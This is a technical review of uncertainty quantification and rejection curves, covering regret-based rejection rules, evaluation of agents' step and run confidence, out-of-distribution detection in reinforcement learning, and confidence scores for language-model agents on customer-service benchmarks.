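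Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that the drop in accuracy comes from the measure, mutual information. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information between the bias and the next toss is 0.28 bits. If evidence narrows the bias to either about 0.91 or about 0.09, the mutual information rises to 0.57 bits, even though the bias is now less uncertain. Nodes about which the model has almost no information could therefore get low scores and remain until the end of the curve. Two other epistemic measures computed from the same model showed no such drop, which supports this explanation. But a correct epistemic score could also produce a drop if many of the nodes with the lowest epistemic uncertainty have random labels. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how random each node's label is.

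### Rejecting by regret

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a rejection rule for which epistemic uncertainty is the right score. Let θ be the unknown parameters that determine the true probabilities, D the training data, ℓ the loss, and h(x, θ) the prediction of someone who knows θ. The system pays

- ℓ(ŷ, y) − ℓ(h(x, θ), y) if it predicts ŷ, and
- a fixed cost δ if it rejects.

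They prove that the best rule makes the ordinary Bayesian prediction when the expected regret E(x, D) is at most δ, and rejects otherwise. E(x, D) is the average of the first expression over the values of θ and y that remain plausible given the data. The loss of h(x, θ) doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so subtracting it leaves the best prediction unchanged. After the subtraction, the expected loss on each input is E(x, D) if the system predicts and δ if it rejects, and the system takes the option with the smaller loss, as in Chow's rule.

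For 0/1 loss the expected regret is

E(x, D) = average over θ of max p(y | x, θ) − max p(y | x, D).

This difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the fair coin and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the rare input, where one of two labels is certain but the model has not learned which. With any δ between 0 and 0.5, the rule keeps the coin and rejects the rare input.

When the prediction is a whole probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label (log loss), the expected regret equals the mutual information. This complicates the diagnosis in the graph study. Learning the true bias reduces expected log loss more for someone who has narrowed it to 0.91 or 0.09 than for someone who finds every bias plausible, so mutual information ranks the two correctly by expected regret. However, it is a poor measure of how little each of them knows.

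Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a random cubic curve, generated noisy points from it and fitted a model. They plotted average regret against coverage for different rejection scores. The epistemic score had the smallest area under the curve at every training-set size. With little data, the total score did almost as well, because epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total. With more data, noise made up most of it, and the total score behaved like a purely aleatoric one.

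The experiment confirms the theorem under its assumptions, since the model had the right form for the data and the test measured the quantity that the rule minimises. Franc and Paplham leave real tasks to future work. In those tasks, researchers can only approximate the expected regret.

### The ground truth a regret curve needs

To plot actual regret, a researcher needs the true probability of every label for each test input. Suppose 30 of 50 people label a blurry photograph "cat" and 20 label it "dog". A model that answers "dog" has a 0.6 chance of error against these labels, of which 0.4 is unavoidable and 0.2 is regret. An ordinary test set has only one label for the photograph, probably "cat", so the researcher sees one error and can't separate the regret from the unavoidable part. Averaging over many photographs gives the model's error rate, but not the error rate of the best possible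 predictor, which the researcher would have to subtract to get the regret.

Paplhám and colleagues therefore used data sets with repeated human labels. One of them, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Even these labels are only a substitute for repeated outcomes, because annotators can disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog when the answer isn't random. For events that happen once, such as a patient's relapse, nobody can collect repeated outcomes.

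One study ranked 14 uncertainty methods by ordinary selective prediction and by regret, using log loss for the image classifiers. On CIFAR-10H the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, so the ordinary test was a good substitute for the regret test. But this agreement depends on the data and the training. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree images, the correlation was 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image and 0.25 for networks trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels. Training on the full distribution removed much of the regret, whose median share of the total risk fell from 0.59 to 0.23. The remaining risk was mostly aleatoric, so ranking by risk no longer resembled ranking by regret.

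Paplhám and colleagues also prove that ordinary selective prediction and the regret task are the two ends of one family. If an operator limits both the average loss and the average regret on the kept items, the best score is (1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic, with λ between ½ and 1. This score ranks inputs by total uncertainty at λ = ½ and by epistemic uncertainty alone at λ = 1. A method that had separated the two kinds of uncertainty could do well across the whole range by changing the weights, so performance across the range tests separation more directly than any single curve. Current methods gain little from changing the weights. On the two data sets where risk and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came a median of only 4 and 9 per cent closer to the optimum than its best single estimate.

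Regret curves don't fully resolve the rare-input case either. When a prediction happens to be right, its actual regret is zero, so rejecting the input still looks like a mistake. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object that no one could have determined from the training data that the prediction was right. They average the loss over all the truths that remain plausible given that data, so a lucky guess still counts as risky. They needed to know exactly which truths were plausible, so they kept the real inputs of 13 data sets but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. Most of the 17 methods they tested tracked the spread of plausible truths better than they tracked this average loss, because the methods missed systematic errors in the model's predictions.

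### Whether the source of an error matters

Defenders of the ordinary curve can reply that a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when the error was unavoidable. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* uses rejection curves because they match how a second-opinion system works. Similarly, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses total uncertainty to indicate how reliable a prediction is overall, and its two parts to show where the doubt comes from. The reply seems right when the decision is whether to trust an output. A regret rule would release a 50:50 diagnosis as long as no predictor could do better, and few patients would consider that diagnosis trustworthy.

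Which kind of uncertainty should trigger a rejection depends on what happens afterwards. Adding the best predictor's loss to both options in Franc and Paplham's rule doesn't change the decision, but predicting then incurs the model's own loss, and rejecting incurs the best predictor's loss plus δ. The rule therefore suits a system that can consult an ideal expert who sees the same input, where each consultation adds δ to the loss. If δ is 0.1, consulting the expert about the coin gives an expected loss of 0.6, against 0.5 for guessing, so the system should guess. For the rare input, the loss is 0.1 with the expert and 0.5 for guessing, so the system should ask. An agent that can ask a person or look something up likewise needs to distinguish uncertainty that help would reduce from randomness that would remain.

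Chow's rule instead gives every rejection the same penalty, which fits a doctor who can order a decisive test. If ordering that test carries a penalty of 0.1, the system should reject both the coin and the rare input, and total uncertainty is the right score.

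## What changes when predictions become actions

An agent that withholds an action may face a different situation at its next step, or have no next step. Anyone who draws an accuracy-rejection curve for an agent must therefore decide what counts as one item, what to measure instead of accuracy, and what happens after a rejection.

An item can be a single step or a whole run. *GroundControl* (2026), for example, gives each run of a navigating agent one uncertainty score and draws a risk-coverage curve over the runs. An item can also be a question about which of two policies will earn the higher return, as in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022).

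The curve can plot the share of correct actions, the average return or the task success rate instead of accuracy. *GroundControl* plots one curve for success and another for path efficiency. A run that reaches its goal after a long detour gets full credit on the first curve but only partial credit on the second.

After a rejection, the system can stop the run, take a default action such as braking, or hand the decision to a person or a stronger model. Many published curves are computed without choosing any of these responses. *GroundControl* does not change the policy and only excludes rejected runs from the average. *CUSP* (2026), which scores the answers of several agents that reason together, computes the AUARC in the usual way and notes that this offline measure "does not by itself demonstrate an online abstention policy".

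### The rejection rule changes the states

For single steps, the choice of what follows a rejection cannot wait, because it affects the data. Let π(s) be the action that the agent's policy chooses in state s, u(s) the uncertainty score, t the threshold and b(s) the action that the fallback takes. The combined system follows the policy

π_t(s) = π(s) if u(s) ≤ t, and b(s) otherwise.

Write dₖ(s) for the probability of being in state s at step k, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then

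dₖ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₖ(s) · P(s′ | s, π_t(s)), summed over all s.

Only the starting distribution d₁ is independent of the threshold. From the second step on, the states depend on the policy, the score, the threshold and the fallback. A log recorded without rejections follows the same equation with π in place of π_t. Deleting the uncertain steps from that log keeps later states that the rejection rule would have prevented and cannot add the states that the fallback would have led to, so the resulting curve does not describe what would have happened under the rejection rule.

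Rejecting one step can therefore change the steps that follow, unless every rejection falls on the last step of a run. A rejection rate calculated from logged runs can also be wrong. If an expert steers a robot into a room that the agent has never seen, the agent may ask for help several more times, and none of those requests appears in the log. Changing the threshold can change which steps occur, so an exact curve generally needs new runs for every point.

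### Two scores with the same logged curve

Suppose an agent attempts a two-step task 100 times. In 20 runs it makes an error at step one, which makes step two wrong as well. In the other 80 runs both steps are right. The log contains 200 steps, 40 of them wrong, so the base accuracy is 80 per cent.

Score A flags the 20 wrong second steps, and score B flags the 20 wrong first steps. Both give the same low value to every other step. With either score, rejecting the flagged steps removes 10 per cent of the log and leaves 180 steps, of which 160 (88.9 per cent) are correct. The two scores therefore have identical curves on the log. They also match on every summary that depends only on the ranking, including the AUROC of errors, which is 0.75 for both.

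Now suppose that an expert takes over each flagged step, 20 steps with either score, and that nobody can undo an error at step one. With score A, the expert takes over in 20 runs that have already failed, so task success stays at 80 per cent. With score B, the expert gets the first step right and the agent completes the run, so task success rises to 100 per cent. The table shows how the comparison between the scores depends on the fallback.

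| What happens at a flagged step | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator deletes it from the log | 88.9% of remaining steps right | 88.9% of remaining steps right |
| The run stops | 80 runs succeed, 20 stop after an error | 80 runs succeed, 20 stop before any error |
| An expert takes it, and first-step errors are permanent | 80 runs succeed | 100 runs succeed |
| An expert takes it and can also repair step one | 100 runs succeed | 100 runs succeed |

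When the expert is in place and first-step errors are permanent, the logged curve is accurate for score A, because no steps follow the ones it flags. The curve is too low for score B. The agent still takes 180 steps itself, but all of them are correct, because the second steps that were wrong in the log, 20 in all, now follow correct first steps.

The result for B assumes that the agent can continue correctly from the expert's first step. In the log, the agent got the second step right in all 80 runs where its first step was correct, which supports the assumption. But the other 20 runs may be harder, and the agent might have failed at the second step even if the expert had taken the first. This can't be checked from the log, because the agent never continued from a correct first step in those runs.

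*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, lists a related limitation of risk-coverage curves. The curves do not account for the consequences of abstaining partway through a run, when some work is done and some effects may be irreversible. For example, an agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person. Lin and colleagues therefore want warnings to come early enough for recovery. Score A's warnings are correct, since every run it flags fails, but they come too late when errors are permanent. The intervention advantage is the expected gain from intervening now rather than letting the agent continue. It is zero at each of A's flags and one successful run at each of B's.

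Recording runs with the rejection rule switched on creates a different problem, because a score that determines when a run stops also determines which later steps can be observed. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off this kind of control while testing the score, or correcting for the selection. An operator may therefore need runs with the rule off to evaluate the score and runs with it on to evaluate the whole system.

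### What counts as a correct action

An accuracy-rejection curve over an agent's steps needs a label for every step, but several actions may be equally good. A driver can pass a fallen branch on the left or on the right. A policy that gives each side a probability of 0.5 has maximum entropy over the two options, although both are safe. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that a low action probability may therefore reflect a choice between equivalent actions. One minus the highest probability estimates a classifier's chance of error, but not an agent's. A common training method also changes the action probabilities by rewarding the policy for staying random.

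Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, offers another way to score an action. The value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. An action's loss could be how far its value falls below the best available value. But these values depend on who acts next. Overtaking on a narrow road may be fine if an expert drives afterwards and dangerous if the agent continues, so a new rejection rule can change the labels as well as the states.

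Rewards often arrive only at the end of a run, so someone has to decide which steps earned or lost them. Lin and colleagues compare two conventions. One counts a step as a success if it achieves its local goal, and the other if the whole run can still succeed afterwards. Deleting old backups to free disk space is a success under the first convention, but not under the second if the agent later needs one of them.

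The second convention fits the purpose better, but its labels are hard to get. Evaluators can estimate the chance of success after a step by letting the agent continue from there many times. With 20 continuations per step, an estimated success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. A 50-step run then requires 1,000 continuations.

In the two-step example, whether the curve distinguishes the two scores depends on how the steps are labelled. Suppose the evaluator marks only the step that lost the run as an error, because no second step could have saved the run. The log then has 20 errors and a base accuracy of 90 per cent. Rejecting the steps flagged by score A lowers accuracy to 88.9 per cent, while rejecting those flagged by score B raises it to 100 per cent. The better score now has the better curve, but only because the evaluator already knew which step lost each run.

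### Many steps, few runs

Steps from the same run tend to succeed or fail together, so a log holds less evidence than its length suggests. In the example, the two steps of a run are always both right or both wrong. The 200 steps carry as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error of the base accuracy is 4.0 percentage points instead of 2.8. More generally, if each run has m steps and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n steps are worth about

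n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent steps. Fifty runs of 40 steps with a correlation of 0.1 give 2,000 steps that are worth about 408.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps for two small open models in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The correlation between success at a step and success at all the steps before it varied with how success was defined. It was 0.40 for one model and 0.27 for the other when success meant progress towards the goal, but only 0.04 and 0.02 when it meant not moving further from the goal. For confidence intervals, they advise resampling whole runs, which keeps dependent steps together.

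Pooling steps from different points in a run causes another problem. In another of their experiments, an agent took up to six search steps to answer each of 300 questions. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. On average, this probability was 17 percentage points too low at step one and 32 points too high at step six. A confidence of 0.7 therefore meant something different early and late in a run, but a pooled curve would rank the two equally.

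Long runs also add more items to a pooled curve, and in this experiment they failed more often. Runs of three steps succeeded 77 per cent of the time, while runs of six succeeded 13 per cent of the time. The step number alone ranked outcomes nearly as well as the stated probability (AUROC 0.56 against 0.59), so a score that appears to predict failure may largely reflect how many steps the agent has taken.

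### Uncertainty as a reason to act

During training, high uncertainty can be a good reason to take an action. Suppose a familiar action always gives a reward of 1. An untried action gives either 0 every time or 1.8 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. For a single attempt, the untried action is worse because its expected reward is 0.9. With ten attempts, the agent can try it once and then keep whichever action is better. Its total reward is 18 if the untried action gives 1.8 and 9 if it gives 0, for an average of 13.5, compared with 10 from the familiar action alone. An agent that rejected uncertain actions would never learn whether the untried action was better.

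The argument applies only to epistemic uncertainty. If the second action gave a reward of 0 or 1.8 at random on each attempt, the agent would learn nothing useful about the next attempt by trying it. Thompson sampling, a common exploration method, uses this distinction by having the agent draw one plausible account of the rewards from its epistemic uncertainty and take the best action under that account.

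### Four requirements from reinforcement learning

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) proposed four requirements for an agent's uncertainty estimates, two for training and two for testing. They added four uncertainty methods to a deep Q-network, which learns the expected return of each action. The methods were ensembles, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), deep kernel learning and posterior networks. The last two assign high uncertainty to states far from the training data. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. Each setting had five training runs.

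| Requirement | Methods that met it |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty about the training environment falls with more training | Posterior network |
| Sampling actions from epistemic uncertainty speeds up learning, compared with aleatoric sampling | Dropout, ensemble, posterior network |
| Epistemic uncertainty is higher in very different environments | Deep kernel learning, posterior network |
| Epistemic sampling earns more reward in new environments than aleatoric sampling | Dropout, ensemble, posterior network |

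Deep kernel learning is missing from the two rows on sampling because it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

A method can meet these requirements without ranking the agent's errors well. A score that shrank with training time would meet the first, even if it were the same in every state. The sampling tests measure the reward of an agent that uses its uncertainty to choose actions. They give good evidence that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to exploration, but a gain in reward doesn't show that the most uncertain steps are where the agent errs.

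The main test of the third requirement used states made of random noise. Dropout and ensembles did poorly on it, which is a serious fault. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because an agent in use is more likely to meet a plausible situation that differs from training in one important way.

Charpentier and colleagues came closer to a rejection test when they disturbed the environments by increasing amounts and recorded both reward and uncertainty. Stronger disturbances to states and actions reduced reward, and deep kernel learning and posterior networks mostly became more uncertain as disturbances grew. The average uncertainty of these two methods was therefore higher in settings where the agent did worse. An operator choosing which steps to hand over would still need to know how the uncertainty score ranks steps within a run.

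### Detecting unfamiliar states

Separate research on out-of-distribution states, meaning states unlike those in the agent's training, also addresses the third requirement. Researchers typically record normal runs, create abnormal ones and compute an AUROC, here the probability that an abnormal state has a higher score than a normal one. This method is convenient because the researchers introduce the abnormality themselves, so they know where it begins and don't have to decide which actions were correct.

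Familiarity depends on the trained policy as well as the environment. Bykovets and colleagues studied agents that learn only from their latest policy's runs and may therefore forget states they visited early in training. Their tests used simulated robots with altered gravity, friction or body size, and recordings of Atari games at levels the agents had not reached. On the Atari games, scores based on action probabilities were close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.53. Scores based on disagreement between partly overlapping sub-networks about the expected return had AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.88 across all eight tasks.

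One of the highest AUROCs in that study, 0.97, came from an ensemble that controlled a two-legged robot very poorly, earning a reward of 129 against 2,959 for an ordinary agent. Bykovets and colleagues explain that its policy had collapsed and produced almost no variation in its normal runs, so any other state stood out. As with the damaged classifier of Ding and colleagues, the measure improved while the system got worse. Studies should therefore report the agent's reward alongside detection scores.

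Later work showed that the kind of abnormality matters as much as the detector. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier tests mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes related errors at every step. They kept the amount of noise constant and changed only how it was correlated over time. A leading detector, which compares each new state with a prediction, averaged AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.59 on the three new kinds of test. Their own detector, which examines the last ten steps together, outperformed the others in 30 of 32 settings. But the prediction-based detector was generally better on older tests with severe disturbances.

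They also measured how long detection took, because an operator can't tell from an AUROC when to raise an alarm. With thresholds set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of normal runs, their detector took an average of 20 or 28 steps in the simplest new test, depending on the correlation pattern. The prediction-based detector averaged 200, the value assigned to runs that ended without an alarm. Measuring detection time partly addresses the problem in the two-step example, but the acceptable delay depends on when the damage becomes permanent.

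In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) accounted for the agent's influence on its own future states. They tested eight detectors on nine faults in the spacecraft task, using 20 faulty runs per fault. For a stuck engine control or altered physics, they introduced the fault during the run, so the agent's later actions responded to it. For sensor faults, they edited the recorded observations after the run.

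The best detectors reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on three of the edited sensor faults. The best AUROC was only 0.70 for delayed observations and 0.64 for a live fault that altered the physics only when the main engine fired. The near-perfect results need some caution because the agent steered by clean readings in the edited runs, whereas a real faulty sensor would also mislead the policy and send the spacecraft along a different path. A curve made by deleting steps has the same weakness.

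Every fault began at step 166, so a score that rises during any run could separate the steps before a fault from those after it without detecting the fault. Mittag and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each faulty run with a normal one at the same steps. One detector looked strong without this control but fell to 0.54 with it.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states might not find the agent's errors, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in a situation it has met thousands of times and can cope well with a new one. The agents of Charpentier and colleagues kept earning high rewards under altered dynamics when they used epistemic sampling, so handing over control there would have brought little benefit. Detecting a fault also does not mean that the fallback can deal with it. The best detector of Mittag and colleagues reached 0.92 for the stuck engine control, but a human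 pilot who took over would be sending commands to the same stuck engine.

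## Rejecting policy comparisons and finished runs

A finished run has no later steps, so an evaluator can remove it from the results without changing any other run. Removing a prediction about runs that haven't started, such as which of two policies would earn more, doesn't change any run either. In both cases, the accuracy-rejection curve therefore means the same thing as it does for a classifier.

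The runs must still be independent. If an agent sells the last seat on a flight in its tenth run, the eleventh may fail because the flight is full, and removing the tenth from the results doesn't make the seat available again. Rejecting a finished run also doesn't undo it. If the agent has cancelled the wrong booking, a low confidence score can only prompt someone to check the run and repair the damage.

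### Predicting which policy earns more

Koul and colleagues study policy comparisons that rely only on recorded data. Their example is a farm manager with records of past seasons who wants to know which of two irrigation policies will do better. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is its expected reward over the next h steps,

V(π, s, h) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(h−1) Rₕ₋₁],

where Rₖ is the reward at step k and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Each query gives two policies, a starting state for each and a horizon h, and asks which side has the higher value. The system returns an answer and a confidence. A query may cover 50 decisions, but they all take place inside one item, so the answer is simply right or wrong.

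The queries come from seven simulated environments. In four, a ball rolls through a maze to a goal, and in the other three (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), a robot runs or hops. For each environment, the researchers trained a set of policies and picked four that differed in quality and behaviour. They collected starting states from runs of random, trained and mixed policies, so that many lay outside the usual starting conditions. For each horizon of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps, they drew 2,000 queries and estimated the true values by running both sides of each query in the simulator. They then discarded every query whose two values differed by less than 10 and randomly kept 1,500 of the rest.

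The system that answers the queries has no access to the simulator. In the standard version, it trains 100 models of the environment on the recorded data, and each model simulates both policies. The answer is the majority vote, and the confidence is the share of models that agree with it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A second confidence score is the highest confidence level at which an interval around the average difference in value across the models excludes zero. A third is the highest level at which separate intervals for the two policies' values do not overlap.

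With voting, the system was wrong on 36 to 39 per cent of the HalfCheetah queries, depending on which of five data sets it learned from. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was 0.21 to 0.24. For Walker2d, the error rate was 15 to 17 per cent and the AURC was 0.06 to 0.07. Errors became more common as the horizon grew, rising on HalfCheetah from 19 per cent at 10 steps to 43 per cent at 50, which is not much better than guessing. Koul and colleagues expected this, because small errors in a learned model build up over a long simulation. Increasing the ensemble from 10 models to 100 made little difference to the AURC.

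### Few usable thresholds

A score that ranks queries at random has an expected AURC equal to the error rate at full coverage. The HalfCheetah areas of 0.21 to 0.24 are well below the 0.36 to 0.39 expected from random ranking. In most cases, however, every threshold that accepted any queries accepted more than half of them. More than half of the queries must therefore have shared the highest confidence, so an operator who wanted to keep only the safest third could not select them.

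The missing half of the curve also distorts the area. Koul and colleagues start every curve at zero risk and zero coverage and draw a straight line to the first measured point. This makes a score with few thresholds look better than it is. A confidence score that never varied would get an area of half the error rate. For HalfCheetah, that is 0.18 to 0.19, better than the area the voting score achieved.

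This doesn't mean that voting is worse than a constant score. Suppose the error rate is 0.37 on all queries and 0.30 on the most confident 60 per cent, so the score is somewhat useful. If a straight line extends the curve from there to zero error at zero coverage, the area is 0.224, against 0.185 for a constant score. If the curve instead stays at 0.30 down to zero coverage, the useful score has the lower (better) area, at 0.314 against 0.37.

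Koul and colleagues justify the straight lines by noting that an operator can switch at random between two thresholds. But an operator who switches at random between accepting every query and accepting none has an error rate of 0.37 on accepted queries at any coverage, so their argument supports a flat line at the left end of the curve.

The comparison of the three confidence scores has the same problem. On HalfCheetah, the interval method, which uses the average difference, had an area of 0.191 and voting had 0.219. The researchers took this as evidence for the interval method, but half the error rate is 0.187, so the method did about as well as a constant score. It also offered fewer thresholds, which reached only 20 per cent of the equal bins along the coverage axis, compared with 46 per cent for voting. This is probably because an interval around the average of 100 models is narrow, so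 it excludes zero at a very high confidence level for almost every query.

Their other ranking measure counts pairs in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one. The interval method does better on this too, at 0.006 against 0.044. However, the measure doesn't count ties as mistakes, so a method that gave every answer the same confidence would get a perfect 0.

### The effect of removing near-ties

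Discarding queries with nearly equal values makes the labels more reliable, since a small error in the simulator's estimate could otherwise reverse the correct answer. It also raises the start of the curve. Suppose 200 of 1,000 queries are near-ties, and the system gets half of these and 90 per cent of the others right. Its base accuracy is 0.82. If its confidence score is lowest on the near-ties, rejecting them first raises accuracy to 0.90. Once the evaluator has removed the near-ties, the base accuracy is already 0.90, and the score gets no credit for recognising close comparisons.

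That skill matters to a farm manager choosing between two sensible policies, because many of the manager's questions will be close. But mistakes on close questions lose little value. If two policies would earn 500 and 495, choosing the worse one loses 5, but under 0/1 loss this counts as much as a mistake that loses 300. Plotting the average value lost would let the evaluator keep the near-ties and give them little weight.

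The fixed cutoff also affects the comparison of horizons. Ignoring discounting, one policy must earn at least 1 more per step on average to create a gap of 10 over 10 steps, but only 0.2 more per step over 50 steps. The short queries that passed the filter therefore compare policies that differ more per step, which may explain part of the rise in errors with the horizon.

### Finished runs of language-model agents

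The usual scores for a single answer from a language model are the probability of the generated text, the model's stated confidence, and the agreement among several sampled answers. An agent's run contains many generated texts, along with replies from users and tools, and a finished-run curve needs one score for the whole run.

Much of the recent evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests in simulated airline, retail and telecom services. The agent talks to a simulated user, calls tools and must follow the company's policy. Whether a run succeeds depends mainly on the final state of the database or other systems.

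*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the usual scores on runs by the open model Qwen3.5-27B. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the same benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of errors, which here is the probability that a failed run has lower confidence than a successful one.

| Model | Score | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
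|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sequence probability | 0.205 | 0.301 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Stated confidence | 0.485 | 0.523 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Token log-probability | – | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stated confidence | – | 0.575 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Token log-probability | – | 0.469 | 0.645 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Stated confidence | – | 0.523 | 0.580 |

Most of these values are close to the 0.5 expected from a random score. The values for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom provide very little evidence, because it failed only four of the 114 tasks, a success rate of 96.5 per cent.

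Newer methods try to use the structure of the run. Ma and colleagues propose RUPA, in which the risk at each step is the entropy of the model's output plus a weighted average of the risks at related earlier steps. An earlier step has a large weight if the agent is now repeating it, and a smaller one if it only came just before. The weights also shrink with the number of steps in between. On τ²-bench, RUPA reached AUROCs from 0.577 to 0.877 across six models. UProp, an earlier method based on how much each decision depends on those before it, did better on two of the six.

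The choice of agent made more difference than the choice of method. Plain entropy had an AUROC of 0.815 on runs by Gemma4-31B, higher than RUPA's result for any of the other five models. RUPA beat the next best method by between 0.010 and 0.048, averaged over three benchmarks.

### When confidence points the wrong way

The AUROC of 0.205 means that in about four of five pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the higher sequence probability. An operator who rejected the runs with the lowest probability would mostly throw away successes, and the accuracy-rejection curve would fall below the random curve. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If 13 of 50 airline runs fail, a random score's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.09, so 0.205 is more than three standard errors below 0.5.

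Run length can produce such a result. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (short pieces of text) the agent writes, so every additional token lowers it. Suppose each token has an average log-probability of −0.1 in good and bad runs alike. If successful runs take 400 tokens and the agent gives up after 200 in failed ones, the totals are −40 and −20, and every failed run gets a higher confidence score than the successful ones. In another task, failed runs might last 800 tokens and reach −80. The same score would then separate failures from successes perfectly, although the token probabilities hold no information about errors in either case.

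An evaluator can check for this by comparing runs of similar length, or by testing length alone as a score. Pooling different kinds of task can also hide the problem. In their main comparison, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.547 for sequence probability on τ²-bench with Qwen3.5-27B, well above the values they found for airline and retail separately. If one domain has a higher success rate and shorter runs, pooling could raise the AUROC above 0.5 even though the score tends to rank failed runs above successful ones within each domain.

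Length in tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on τ²-bench and on BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions. One of their scores takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each turn and then averages over turns, which removes the direct effect of length. On the airline tasks, its AUROC was still 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.25 for MiniMax-M3.

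Of the 240 AUROCs for scores based on token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5, but only 21 had 95 per cent confidence intervals entirely below it. The ranking is therefore reversed in some settings, though many of the low values could be due to chance. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of 0.205 into 0.795, but the operator would need labelled runs to know when to do it. For GPT-4o mini, for example, the lowest per-token probability of any turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks.

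### Why step probabilities do not multiply

Multiplying an agent's stated probabilities of success at each step can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even when each stated probability is well calibrated. Lin and colleagues show why with a fair coin.

Both steps of a two-step run depend on the same coin toss, and the run succeeds only if both steps do. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds with probability 0.5. If step one succeeds on heads and step two on tails, the run never succeeds. The step probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only them can give the run's correct probability of success in both.

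The missing quantity is the correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the coin, the second term is 0.25 when ρ = 1 and −0.25 when ρ = −1, which gives 0.5 and 0. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.4, the run succeeds with probability 0.846, compared with 0.81 if the steps were independent. The gap can become much larger in long runs. If each of twenty steps succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole run succeeds 36 per cent of the time when the steps are independent and 95 per cent of the time when a single shared cause decides them all.

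For longer runs, the correlations between pairs of steps are not enough either. The exact rule multiplies conditional probabilities. The factor for step five, for instance, is the probability that step five succeeds given that steps one to four did. An agent could state these probabilities, but it may not know whether its earlier steps succeeded. For example, a date copied incorrectly at step two can look normal at step five.

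Overconfidence at each step makes the product too high, and positive correlation between steps makes it too low, so the two errors can offset each other. Lin and colleagues measured both. On short chains of questions, overconfidence had the larger effect, and the product overstated the chance of success. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, with up to 50 steps, they excluded overconfidence by multiplying the steps' actual success rates. This product was too low at every length beyond the first few steps.

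This assumes that one failed step ruins the run. If an agent can repeat a failed search, it may still succeed, which is another reason the product would understate its chances.

### Product, minimum and average

A rejection curve uses scores only to rank the runs, so the product of the step confidences may still be a good score even if it is badly calibrated. But other ways of combining the confidences produce different rankings. The table compares three runs. Run A has three steps, each with a confidence of 0.9. Run B has ten steps, each with a confidence of 0.95. Run C has ten steps, with a confidence of 0.5 at step two and 0.99 at the others.

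| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Most to least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | B, A, C |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | B, C, A |
| Average weighted towards late steps | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | C, B, A |

The last row weights each step by its number. Run C ranks last under the product and first under this rule, although its step confidences are the same in both.

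Each rule suits a different kind of task. The product is right when every step must succeed and the steps are independent, but it penalises long runs. The minimum fits tasks where one bad step makes the whole run fail, though a long run is more likely to contain a low value by chance. Averaging removes the direct effect of length but can hide a single very bad step. A weighted average works if the weights match the importance of the steps, but someone has to know that importance or learn it from labelled runs.

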